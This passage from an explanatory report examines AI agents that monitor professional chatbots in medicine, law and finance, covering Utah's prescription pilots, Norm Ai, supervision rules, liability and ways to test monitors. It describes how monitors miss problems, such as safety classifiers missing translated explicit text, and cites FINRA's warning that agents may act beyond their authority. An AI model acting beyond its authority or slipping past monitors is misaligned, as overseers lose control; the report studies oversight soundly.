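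The low price of a renewal gives the company a reason to want fewer physician reviews. Doctronic charged $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and said the fee might fall as the programme grew. At the $200 an hour assumed in earlier examples, $4 buys 72 seconds of a physician's time. The state says its agreements give companies nothing to gain from escalating less. That may be true of the contract terms, but a company would probably still save on physicians' time by escalating fewer cases.

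The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the plan to reduce physician review. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce declined a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointing out that a physician still reviewed every renewal. This addressed the concern about current patients but not the one about later phases. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, raised the second concern more directly in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), arguing that staged designs turn human review from a continuous check into an occasional one.

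The state later removed butalbital, an ingredient in a headache remedy, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list. The first term ran until October 2026, and extending it required a new state decision. Federal regulators are unlikely to add their own check, since the Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

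### From renewals to new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, including one in which an AI chooses the drug. Nolla Health's app scans the patient's face, grades the acne, and uses the grade and the patient's medical history to select one of eight creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it.

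The drugs carry little risk, mostly of redness, dryness or peeling. It is less clear whether the app would recognise a rash that isn't acne, or a patient who needs a dermatologist. A reviewer who sees only the chosen cream could miss either mistake, so she would also need the scan and the patient's history.

Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This gives Nolla's review one advantage over Doctronic's, because a reviewer the company did not pick has less reason to be lenient.

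The other two pilots cover prescription renewals by August AI and pelvic floor exercises by Expect Fitness. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes how Expect Fitness uses a patient's questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes and draft an exercise plan, which a physical therapist reviews in the first phase. August AI checks for drug interactions and signs of suicidal thinking before it renews a prescription. Both companies need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human review.

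The state has also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). They will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. They would be more useful if they also measured the results of running pilots, because the agreement figures so far depend on the companies' monthly reports. The state says it verifies the key figures.

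### Crisis referrals and full review

Mental health services need faster referrals than prescription renewals do. Legion's AI must hand the patient over to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. Grow Therapy's coach shows a crisis line number and notifies the client's therapist. The therapist may be asleep or with another client when the notice arrives, but the client can call the crisis line immediately.

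Alan Health has a physician rate every reply from its medical chatbot, so the staff time required grows with the number of conversations.

Authenticx sells healthcare organisations software that monitors AI agents, so that people don't have to read everything themselves. In *AI Supervision in Healthcare*, the company claims that its software reviews every conversation, has been 99% accurate across more than 372,000 interactions and has cut manual safety review by 90%.

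The 99% accuracy figure doesn't show how many safety problems the software catches. If 1% of conversations contain a safety problem, software that never flags anything is also 99% accurate. Over 372,000 interactions, it would miss all 3,720 problems. A 90% cut in manual review is an improvement only if the remaining 10% contains nearly all the cases that matter. A hospital considering the product should ask for its sensitivity for each type of problem, measured on cases that the hospital's own clinicians have read.

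### From a chatbot's alarm to a law firm

Norm Ai has moved some way from the alarm Ma and Nay proposed. Its technology has also powered a law firm since November 2025.

The company's research partnership with Stanford's CodeX, which began in 2025, is closer to the original proposal. *Norm Ai Partners With Stanford CodeX On Agentic AI Governance* reports that Nay expects companies to run business agents, which will do work such as marketing and customer service, and compliance agents, which will supervise them. He called routing nuanced and subjective issues to humans a core challenge of the research.

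Norm Law is one of several law firms that call themselves "AI-native". Law Gazette's *The way that AI-native law firms handle legal tasks and processes* describes such firms as combining AI workflows, tailored to particular kinds of work, with a lawyer's review and approval. In the most automated type, the platform produces routine work by itself and qualified lawyers oversee the output (Wooff, 2026, *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm*).

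Norm Law, which serves financial institutions, had 22 lawyers, nine of them partners, according to the profile it supplied for Chambers' *Norm Law* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Former Sidley Leader Embraces ‘Future,’ Joining AI Law Firm* (2026) reports that Norm Law's chairman, Mike Schmidtberger, previously led the executive committee of Sidley Austin, one of the world's largest law firms. His move suggests that experienced lawyers take the model seriously, but it is not evidence about the error rate.

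In such a firm, a lawyer stands between the AI and the client and can catch bad advice before it does harm. Provided that she reads the work, this is safer than relying on a chatbot's alarm, which may not sound. Norm Ai's *We build the interface between law and AI* promises that AI "handles the volume" while senior attorneys concentrate on the decisions that need them. Junior lawyers or an agent would still have to pick out those decisions. Junior lawyers would need time to read all the work, and an agent could miss cases, just as a chatbot's alarm could.

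Norm Ai's *Norm Law* (2026) mentions thousands of agents at institutions that manage more than $30 trillion, and Norm later put the figure at $35 trillion. Those sums are the assets its customers manage, so they don't show how much the customers use the agents or how well the agents work. An institution with a trillion dollars under management might use one agent to check its brochures. Figures on how much AI-drafted work lawyers corrected, and how many errors clients found afterwards, would be far more informative.

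### AI agents as ethics counsel

In *Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law*, O'Grady and O'Grady (2025) suggest that AI agents could instead monitor the lawyers, acting as ethics counsel, the role of a lawyer who advises colleagues on their professional duties. One of them is a law professor and the other runs a legal technology company.

In one example, an immigration lawyer forgot to send the documents that start a client's biometric checks, and by the time he noticed, it was too late for the asylum hearing. A human ethics adviser would probably not have known about the deadline, but an agent with access to the case file could have seen the asylum application and reminded him in time. Catching missed steps is a better use of an agent than looking for faults in finished advice, because the agent can check the file against a calendar and a definite list of requirements.

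O'Grady and O'Grady's agent would also answer lawyers' questions. If an associate asked to bill two clients for the same hours on an aeroplane, it would say no. In a harder example, a chief executive tells a lawyer in confidence that an employee dumped toxic waste near a town's water supply. The lawyer may disclose this if she reasonably believes it necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The agent would give her the rule, the data on the toxins and the relevant cases, and she would decide whether to disclose.

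Proponents of a separate ethics agent give two main reasons for preferring one. First, it has no career or fee income to protect, so it should be less prone to the motivated reasoning that leads a partner to overlook a conflict of interest. Second, a firm can test and update one ethics agent more easily than it can build ethical knowledge into every AI tool it uses.

The second reason is stronger than the first. An agent may have no financial incentive, but LLMs have other biases, such as greater confidence in answers presented as their own. O'Grady and O'Grady accept that whether AI reduces bias in practice is an empirical question, and they invented their example exchanges with the agent. The first version of such a system could therefore handle deadlines and conflict checks, leaving harder judgments, such as weighing a duty of confidence against a risk of death, for later versions.

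The agent may also send too many reminders. In one of the paper's examples, it reads the lawyer's calendar and reminds her of the rules on honesty before a negotiation. A lawyer who negotiates every week will soon stop reading that message, much as Penda's clinicians disregarded correct advice. The reminder about a meeting with an opponent's former employee is more useful, because it concerns a specific person whom the rules may bar her from contacting directly. In every example, the warning goes to the lawyer whose conduct is at issue, so a firm that wants a check on dishonest lawyers as well as forgetful ones would have to send some warnings to someone else.

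### Client messages and securities rules

Norm Ai's Supervisory AI checks the output of chatbots and internal assistants against financial regulations and a firm's own policies, either in real time or after the conversation. It also looks for complaints, using standards from the SEC and from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. It tags each complaint by type, escalates some, and shows their progress on a dashboard.

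Triage is useful for complaints because clients seldom say that they are complaining. "I moved my account in March and still can't see my shares" could be a question or a grievance, and a broker that treats it as a question may fail to investigate. The agent should refer doubtful cases, because a false alarm takes a compliance officer a few minutes, while a missed complaint could leave a client without her shares.

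Advice is harder to supervise. Norm Ai says its agents detect unauthorised advice and misleading output, but it gives no error rates. The LLM in BlackRock's study missed about half of the advice scattered across harmless replies unless it was given examples. That study tested a different system, so it doesn't show how well Norm Ai's agents perform, but a bank should ask Norm Ai for its miss rate on this kind of advice.

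The product also gives the professional a smaller role than Ma and Nay's proposal did, because it can change an answer before any person sees it. Compliance staff then see the findings and escalations on a dashboard. If the agent rewrites an answer about a client's retirement savings, the client may act on the new wording before anyone qualified has read it. A bank could avoid this by allowing automatic changes only where it has approved the exact text in advance.

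Norm Ai also offers to supervise exchanges between two companies' AI agents with no human involved. It says it can intercept personal data or an unauthorised commitment before an agent sends it. Speed matters more there than in a conversation with a client because two agents could agree to something binding in seconds, so a human can realistically review only what the supervisor has stopped.

### What differs between the three professions

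Urgency varies more in medicine than in law or finance. Advice about chest pain can't wait for a review queue, and a wrong dose can harm a patient the same day. A prescription renewal usually can wait if the patient asks before her tablets run out. Renewals are therefore a reasonable first task for a staged pilot, but there is also less reason to remove the physician's check quickly. Where the check delays a renewal by only a few hours, Utah could keep it for riskier drugs and release safer ones without waiting for it.

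Most legal advice can wait a few hours, so a lawyer can usually read a draft before the client does. Legal errors are harder to count because the harm tends to appear late. A client given the wrong filing deadline may not find out for months, when it is too late to fix the mistake. A three-month trial with no complaints would therefore be weak evidence that a legal chatbot was safe, whereas three months of prescription renewals would reveal at least some of the bad reactions.

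Finance falls between the two. A firm decides when to publish an advertisement, so it can review it first. But a client can act on a chatbot's share tip at once, and the price may have moved before a correction arrives the next morning.

The professions also differ in how much an agent can check against a written rule. It can probably check the most in finance, where rules require certain disclosures and ban certain claims. In medicine, software can match a drug, dose and patient against a record and an approved list, but deciding whether the drug is still right for the patient takes judgement. Law has firm rules for things like double billing and filing dates, but it also has standards such as "reasonably believes" that deliberately leave the decision to the lawyer.

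A good place for a firm to start is work that can wait and has a clear rule, such as checking advertisements for missing disclosures. The worst is personal advice that the client will act on immediately, because the agent is least reliable there and the professional has the least time to correct it. But instant personal advice is what people most want from a chatbot, so commercial demand pushes firms to start there.

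## Who is responsible, and what do professional rules require?

When a supervised chatbot gives a client bad advice, the firm that offers the service is responsible, and the professional who approved the advice may be too. Rules in law, finance and medicine place the duty to supervise on people and firms. A supervisory agent can help them supervise, and they can use its records to show that they took reasonable care, but none of the rules below lets them transfer the duty to software.

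### Lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every US state has adopted in some version. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of nonlawyers. Both require a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give "reasonable assurance" of proper conduct. A lawyer who directly supervises someone must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that person's conduct fits the rules.

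ACC Docket's *GenAI and the In-house Counsel's Duty of Supervision* traces this duty to the 1980s, when lawyers began to rely more on paralegals and other staff. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" in Rule 5.3 to "assistance". Lawrence (2025), in *Synthetic Thought*, writes that the change brings non-human help within the rule, although it was not aimed at AI. Osman (2024), in *Do managerial and supervisory lawyers have an ethical duty to supervise AI*, reaches the same conclusion about California's version, although that version refers to a supervised "person". On this reading, a lawyer who uses a supervisory agent must still supervise the primary model, and must supervise the agent as well.

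Lawrence doubts that anyone can supervise a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, and compares the attempt to rolling dice and fact-checking the result. That seems too pessimistic for a monitor, because a lawyer can test it on cases where she knows the answer, just as she can test a paralegal whose thinking she cannot observe.

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) accepts testing of this kind for some work. It gives the example of a lawyer who uses generative AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already read a smaller set of contracts herself and found the tool's summaries of them accurate, she may not need to read all the rest. By analogy, a firm that had tested its agent on conversations its lawyers had read might rely on the agent to choose which other conversations they should read.

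Opinion 512 also says that lawyers may not rely on generative AI alone to give clients legal advice. If the agent clears an answer about a client's own case and the system sends it without a lawyer's review, two AI tools have advised the client without a lawyer. The opinion does not seem to allow this, however accurate the agent is. A firm could send general information about the law without a lawyer's review and hold everything else for a lawyer. The agent's most important task would then be to distinguish information from advice, which the LLM in BlackRock's study often failed to do. ABA opinions do not bind the states, but a firm would need a good reason to ignore one.

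In August 2025, the California Supreme Court (2025) directed the State Bar to consider adding AI guidance to the comments on its conduct rules, including on "agentic AI" that can plan and carry out tasks. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaces a 2023 version, now addresses such tools. The bar's trustees approved the revision in May 2026, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources*. In an advisory before that vote, the State Bar of California told managers to make sure that generative AI does not "replace appropriate legal analysis, supervision, or quality control". Under that wording, a lawyer can still use an agent to help supervise, but probably cannot hand supervision over to it.

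The State Bar of California has also drafted changes to the conduct rules. Its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* presents them as a response to the court. Dent (2026) points out in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* that they revise only the comments. California's comments help lawyers interpret a rule but are not a basis for discipline, so the changes would clarify the duty to supervise AI without creating a new offence. Stephens, whose employer, Steno, sells services to lawyers, argues in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that the drafts do not deal adequately with systems that do complex legal work under little human oversight.

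### Brokers and investment advisers

FINRA's Rule 3110 leaves "final responsibility for proper supervision" with the brokerage firm. A registered principal, a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam, must review the firm's correspondence about its securities business. The firm must record who reviewed each item, when, and what it did about any significant problem. A note to the rule adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review".

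A registered principal may delegate parts of the review to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it. FINRA has long accepted software that selects messages by keyword, so an LLM that selects them by meaning should also be acceptable, though it cannot be the registered principal. A written communication that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days generally needs a principal's approval before use. If a chatbot gives many clients the same prepared answer, that answer could need approval too.

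In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA says that firms using generative AI to review correspondence should consider the model's reliability and accuracy in their procedures. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, and that their many-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict them.

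The SEC can discipline a brokerage that fails to reasonably supervise someone who breaks securities law. Under section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act, the firm has a defence if it had procedures, and a system for applying them, that it could reasonably expect to prevent and detect the violation. The supervisor must also have done her part without reasonable cause to believe that others were ignoring the procedures. A monitoring agent can be part of such a system, but a long queue of unopened flags would be reasonable cause to believe that the system wasn't working. The defence fits a human broker's misconduct better than a chatbot's, because the chatbot's message is the firm's own communication. The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2026 include checking whether firms have adequate procedures to monitor or supervise their use of AI.

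### Doctors and health insurers

Medical delegation laws also assume a human assistant. The Texas Occupations Code lets a physician delegate a medical act to a "qualified and properly trained person" under her supervision, but she remains responsible for the act. Software is presumably not such a person, so a Texas doctor can use an AI as a tool but cannot delegate medical acts to it.

Newer state laws go further and reserve particular decisions for a human. They differ in how much they leave for an agent to do.

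| State law | What it requires of a human | What an agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | An insurer's medical director reviews each medical-necessity denial and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Clear approvals, prepare the file on a proposed denial |
| California SB 1120 | A physician or other qualified clinician decides whether care is medically necessary | Point out evidence to the clinician |
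| Illinois HB 1806 | A licensed professional conducts the therapy and approves any treatment plan that an AI drafts | Check notes and drafts, but not make an AI therapist lawful |
| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis reviews all the records it creates | Highlight likely errors, but not decide which records to skip |

Arizona's law requires a doctor to see every proposed denial, so an agent cannot affect which ones she sees, only how well she reads them. The law bars her from relying "solely" on the agent's opinion, but she can give it a great deal of weight as long as she adds some judgement of her own. If she signs a denial only because the agent marked it as sound, she breaks the law, though an outsider would have trouble proving it.

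The laws in the table also weaken the economic case for supervisory agents. Texas requires doctors to review all AI-created diagnostic records, so an agent there saves a doctor time only if it helps her review them faster. Utah took the opposite approach in its pilots.

### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. An AI monitor is not a natural person, so it can support the human overseer but cannot replace her. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable her to:

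- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

A reviewer who edits flagged drafts can override an answer but often cannot stop the chatbot, even if the same error has appeared in ten drafts that morning. A firm can give somebody else the power to stop it, but that person needs to know what the reviewer has seen.

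Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe most of the article's duties as duties of care, meaning that the organisation must have monitoring in place but does not guarantee that nobody is harmed. In their view, however, it has an absolute duty to suspend a system when monitoring reveals a risk. They also criticise the Act for encouraging box-ticking, since a regulator can confirm that a step took place without judging whether it made anyone safer. For example, a firm could appoint a qualified overseer but give her more cases than she can read.

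Many professional chatbots are not subject to these duties. The Act lists high-risk uses by purpose. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, has postponed the dates.

| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
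| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping a court research or apply the law | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| A medical device with AI that needs an outside body's approval | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| A law firm's chatbot for clients | Not as such | |
| A chatbot that gives investment advice | Not as such | |

The supervisory agent may be high-risk even if the chatbot it monitors is not. An agent that reads patients' messages and decides who needs emergency care first, for example, is close to what the third row of the table describes.

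### Who is liable when the arrangement fails?

A firm is in the weakest position when the agent has flagged a case and nobody has acted. In the earlier example, reviewers had time to read 300 of 585 flagged conversations. The other 285 flags are written warnings that the firm received but did not read. Even when reviewers read the riskiest cases first, 22 of the unread flags concern serious problems.

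Under Model Rule 5.3(c), a supervising lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's conduct if she knows of it while there is still time to avoid or reduce the harm and fails to take reasonable action. The Model Rules define knowledge as actual knowledge, although a disciplinary board may infer it from the circumstances. A lawyer who never opened the flag can therefore argue that she did not know. The managers who let the queue grow would find it harder to defend themselves, because they were required to set up measures that work. In a negligence suit, the client would need to show only that the firm ought to have known.

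If the agent missed the error, the question is whether the firm took reasonable care in choosing, testing and monitoring it. Kolt (2025) suggests in *Governing AI Agents* adapting a rule from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law on people who act for others. The rule makes a principal liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". It covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

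A monitor's misses are easier to foresee than most AI failures. A firm that has measured its agent's sensitivity at 90% knows the agent will miss about one serious problem in ten, though not which ones, and should be able to explain why it accepted that risk. A firm that never measured sensitivity would have to explain why it relied on the agent without knowing how many serious problems it would miss.

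The firm may want to pass the loss to the company that built the agent, but Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist contract terms that make them pay for unpredictable behaviour. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, which US product liability law also generally excludes. A patient harmed by a missed overdose might therefore sue the agent's developer, while a client who lost a claim through a missed deadline would usually have to sue her law firm.

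Kolt points out that agency law expects more from an agent with special skills, so a monitor built for legal work might have to meet a higher standard than a general chatbot doing the same job. Large AI companies might then, according to Kolt, avoid building specialised monitors and leave the work to smaller firms that build less reliable ones.

The hardest case is the reviewer who approved a bad answer because she had no time to judge it. A heavy workload does not excuse a lawyer, since a comment to Model Rule 1.3 states that a lawyer's workload "must be controlled so that each matter can be handled competently". Under Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer is bound by the rules even when she follows orders, unless her supervisor had reasonably resolved an arguable question. That exception would not cover an order to check a contract in 40 seconds, because no one could reasonably argue that this is enough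 time.

The reviewer's managers may also be in breach, because they set her caseload. UK financial regulation is more explicit about managers' responsibility. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, senior staff at financial firms are personally responsible for what they oversee. A similar rule for AI review would put the name of the person who sets the caseload on file alongside the reviewer's.

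### Can the logs be used against the firm?

In US civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant records from the other, including the agent's logs, unless a privilege protects them. A log might show that the agent flagged an answer at 10:02 and that the reviewer opened it at 11:40 and approved it nine seconds later. A client's lawyer could use that log as strong evidence that she did not review the answer carefully.

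Reed and colleagues argue that this discourages good oversight, because careful monitoring produces proof that a firm knew about a problem, while a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. If the knowledge comes too late to prevent harm but early enough to establish blame, firms "will naturally prefer ignorance". A single finding can also reveal possible breaches of several laws. In Reed and colleagues' example, monitoring required by the UK's financial regulator uncovers bias that may breach financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act.

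The law requires many firms to keep some records. SEC rules require brokers to preserve business communications for at least three years and investment advisers to keep most of their records for five. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A firm that deletes logs once it expects a lawsuit risks court sanctions.

Firms therefore have less incentive to avoid keeping the basic log than to avoid voluntary checks, such as reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, which produces a dated list of the errors the agent missed. The law offers firms limited protection. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, so a firm can lower its referral threshold after an accident without the change counting as an admission. The UK's data protection regulator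 also says it takes self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond to a breach. Regulators who want firms to sample could give the same credit for errors that a firm finds through sampling and corrects.

Logs can also help a firm, because they let it prove that it opened flags within an hour and corrected the problems it found. Without them, the firm would have to rely on its reviewers' memories of thousands of conversations.

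### Confidentiality and privilege

A monitor creates another copy of the conversation, often on another company's servers. The Model Rules require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer also needs the client's informed consent before putting this information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A tool trained on one client's conversations could reveal something about them to a colleague working for that client's opponent. A firm should therefore forbid the vendor to train on its data, limit how long the vendor keeps it, and check whether the vendor's staff can read flagged text. Ma and Hutcheson addressed the problem by running the monitor locally.

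Attorney-client privilege, a separate protection, keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. A client can lose it by sharing the communication with an outsider. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the company's privacy policy gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and that the defendant had used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if the defendant's lawyers had told him to use it.

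Conversations with a chatbot that a law firm runs for its own clients have a stronger claim to privilege, because the clients are using it to get the firm's advice. US courts have long extended the privilege to outsiders who help a lawyer give advice, such as the accountant in *United States v. Kovel* (1961). A monitor arguably plays a similar role if it works under the firm's contract, keeps the text confidential and exists to bring in a lawyer. This argument is reasonable but largely untested. It is much weaker for a general chatbot, because the privilege may not cover messages sent before a lawyer joined.

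US privacy law (HIPAA) lets a clinic send patient data to an outside monitor if its vendor signs an agreement to protect the data. For quality review, the clinic must send only the minimum necessary. A monitor often needs the whole conversation to recognise a dangerous answer, so the clinic should record why a shorter extract would not be enough.

### Necessary help or a way to shift blame?

Kolt argues that human oversight alone is inadequate for AI agents because they work at a speed and scale that people can't match. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on why it is circular to ask humans to check systems designed to outperform them. The proposed remedy is to have other AI agents monitor them, which Kolt calls promising but potentially perilous. The monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and a failure can do more damage if people trust the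 whole system more because it has a monitor.

Reed and colleagues agree about the volume. They want regulators to watch AI systems while they run instead of reviewing isolated outputs afterwards, and they think only automation makes this possible. Microsoft, which sells the kind of technology they recommend, funded the research, although they also propose new duties for AI suppliers.

Their work also contains the main argument on the other side. They write that fair accountability requires both knowledge and control, and that the use of AI divides these among several parties. The developer knows how the model tends to fail, the company that adapts it knows what it changed, and the user knows its clients. A reviewer at the end of this chain has less knowledge and control than any of them, since she sees and can change only one draft. If the law blames her for an error because she made the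 last human decision, everyone earlier in the chain has less reason to prevent such errors.

Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that if liability depends on control, companies can escape it by giving their AI more freedom. The Dutch tax authority tried a version of this defence after an automated system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, arguing that no human had personally decided to discriminate. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for how it uses the output.

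Reed and colleagues propose, as an interim standard, that an AI should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. For a supervisory agent, this could mean doing as well on each conversation or across all of them. Suppose a compliance officer can read 5% of a bank's chatbot conversations and notices 80% of the problems in those she reads, so she finds 4% of all the problems. An agent that reads everything and flags half of the problems is much worse than she is on any single conversation. But if she then corrects 80% of the problems it flags, the bank stops 40% of all the problems, ten times as many as before.

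That is a strong argument for using the agent, but it does not settle who should pay for the other 60%. Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. By that test, the bank should bear most of the liability, since it chose the agent, set the threshold, hired the reviewers and could have switched the chatbot off. The vendor should bear a share if it knew of a weakness and did not disclose it. The compliance officer should answer for careless work on the cases she had time to read.

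## How can a firm test whether the arrangement works?

Reviewers see only the conversations the agent flags, so a firm can learn a lot about false alarms from its own records but almost nothing about missed problems. If the agent misses a wrong filing deadline in the chatbot's advice, the only immediate sign is that the review queue is one case shorter. The client may complain months later, or may never connect her loss with the chatbot. If flags become rarer, the advice may have improved, or the agent may have become worse at finding errors in it.

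To find cases the agent missed, a firm can have experts read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. The sample has to be random because experts who choose conversations that look suspicious may overlook the same cases as the agent.

### Reading what the agent left out

Litigators already do something similar. In US lawsuits, each side searches its own email for relevant documents. In an "elusion test", lawyers read a random sample of what the search left out. Favro, a court-appointed special master, called the test standard practice in a 2023 ruling, *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*.

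The company in that case, Deal Genius, sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had left out and found two relevant ones, or 0.08%. That is far below the 2% that Favro mentions as a possible benchmark. But at that rate the company would have missed about 490 relevant documents, though with only two finds the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800. It had handed over only 54 documents in the round it was testing. Favro told the company to review 50 more documents. A firm should convert its miss rate into a number of clients before deciding that the rate is low.

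A firm that samples only the unflagged cases can still overrate an agent, because reviewers may wrongly confirm false alarms and credit the agent with catching problems that did not exist. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, recommends also sampling documents that people have already reviewed. A firm could apply this to a supervisory agent by having a second expert re-read some of the flagged cases.

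Reading conversations at random is also a slow way to find a rare blind spot. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic grouped conversations by topic and looked for topics that seemed concerning but that its safety classifiers seldom flagged. This showed that the classifiers missed many translations of sexually explicit text. A law firm could look for topics in which clients often mention deadlines but the agent rarely raises a flag. Grouping by topic finds particular weaknesses quickly, but the firm can estimate how many problems the agent misses overall only from the random sample.

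### How many clean cases are enough?

If experts read *n* random conversations and find no problem, the 95% upper bound on the true problem rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). The chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the problem rate is *p*. That chance equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean conversations, the rate could therefore still be 1%.

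In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, 1% contained a serious problem before the agent flagged anything. A clean sample of 300 would barely rule out that the agent was useless. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 90 real problems among the flags, and 9,415 conversations remain unflagged:

| Clean conversations read | Hours at six minutes each | Upper bound on problem rate | Problems possibly missed | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
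|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 282 | 24% |
| 300 | 30 | 1% | 94 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.3% | 28 | 76% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.1% | 9 | 91% |

To show that the agent meets a target of 0.1%, the experts must therefore read 3,000 conversations without finding a problem, which costs $60,000 at $200 an hour. If they find one problem, they need about 4,700 conversations in total to support the same bound. A good agent can still fail this test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the target, a sample of 3,000 has a 78% chance of containing at least one problem.

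The same rule applies to the Boston clinic, where physicians stopped none of the 100 consultations. The true rate of stops among similar patients could be as high as 3%. That figure combines results from two models. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 encounters because the chats had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but with only 50 consultations on each model, the true rate for either one could be as high as about 6%.

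### An audit of 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports such an audit of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the paper's six authors work for the company. Ash is supposed to offer crisis resources when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, and a separate classifier can display a banner with the same information. An LLM judge read each of 20,000 conversations four times. Psychologists then read those that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed.

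They confirmed that 80 conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Stamatis and colleagues report the other three as a failure rate of 0.38%, because they divide by all 800 conversations the judge had flagged. But many of those 800 turned out to involve no risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases, the failure rate is 3.8%.

Clinicians who did not know the judge's verdicts also read 600 conversations drawn at random. Six involved risk, and Ash had offered crisis resources in every one. By the rule of three, failures make up at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of conversations involved risk, so Ash could still have failed in half of those. The judge also flagged all six, a sensitivity of 100%, but the margin of error extends down to 54%.

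In September, a conversation went to the psychologists if it was flagged in at least one of four readings. By December it needed three flags, because the psychologists could not keep up with the false alarms. To see what the stricter threshold might miss, the researchers checked the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags and found no failures. Psychologists had read only 276 of that month's conversations, so the classifier must have assessed some of the 318. Any firm that raises its threshold to suit its staffing should make the same check, preferably before the change.

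### Planted errors, simulated clients and silent running

A firm should test whether the system works before real clients use it. It can run several tests, but they measure different parts of the process.

| Test | What happens | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors planted in drafts | The agent checks answers with known faults | The monitor | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
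| Errors planted in the queue | A reviewer receives the faulty answers as ordinary cases | The reviewer | Whether the agent would have sent them |
| Simulated clients | Actors or LLMs ask questions, and reviewers respond as usual | The whole chain | How real clients write |
| Silent running | The agent flags real conversations, but the flags have no effect | The monitor | How reviewers respond to flags |

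If the agent flags 90% of planted errors and reviewers correct 80% of those that reach them, together they stop about 72%. Both rates need to be measured on a decent number of errors. If a reviewer corrects 40 out of 50 (80%), her true rate could still be anywhere from 66% to 90%. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, which are easy to make, for example by deleting the filing deadline from a sound answer.

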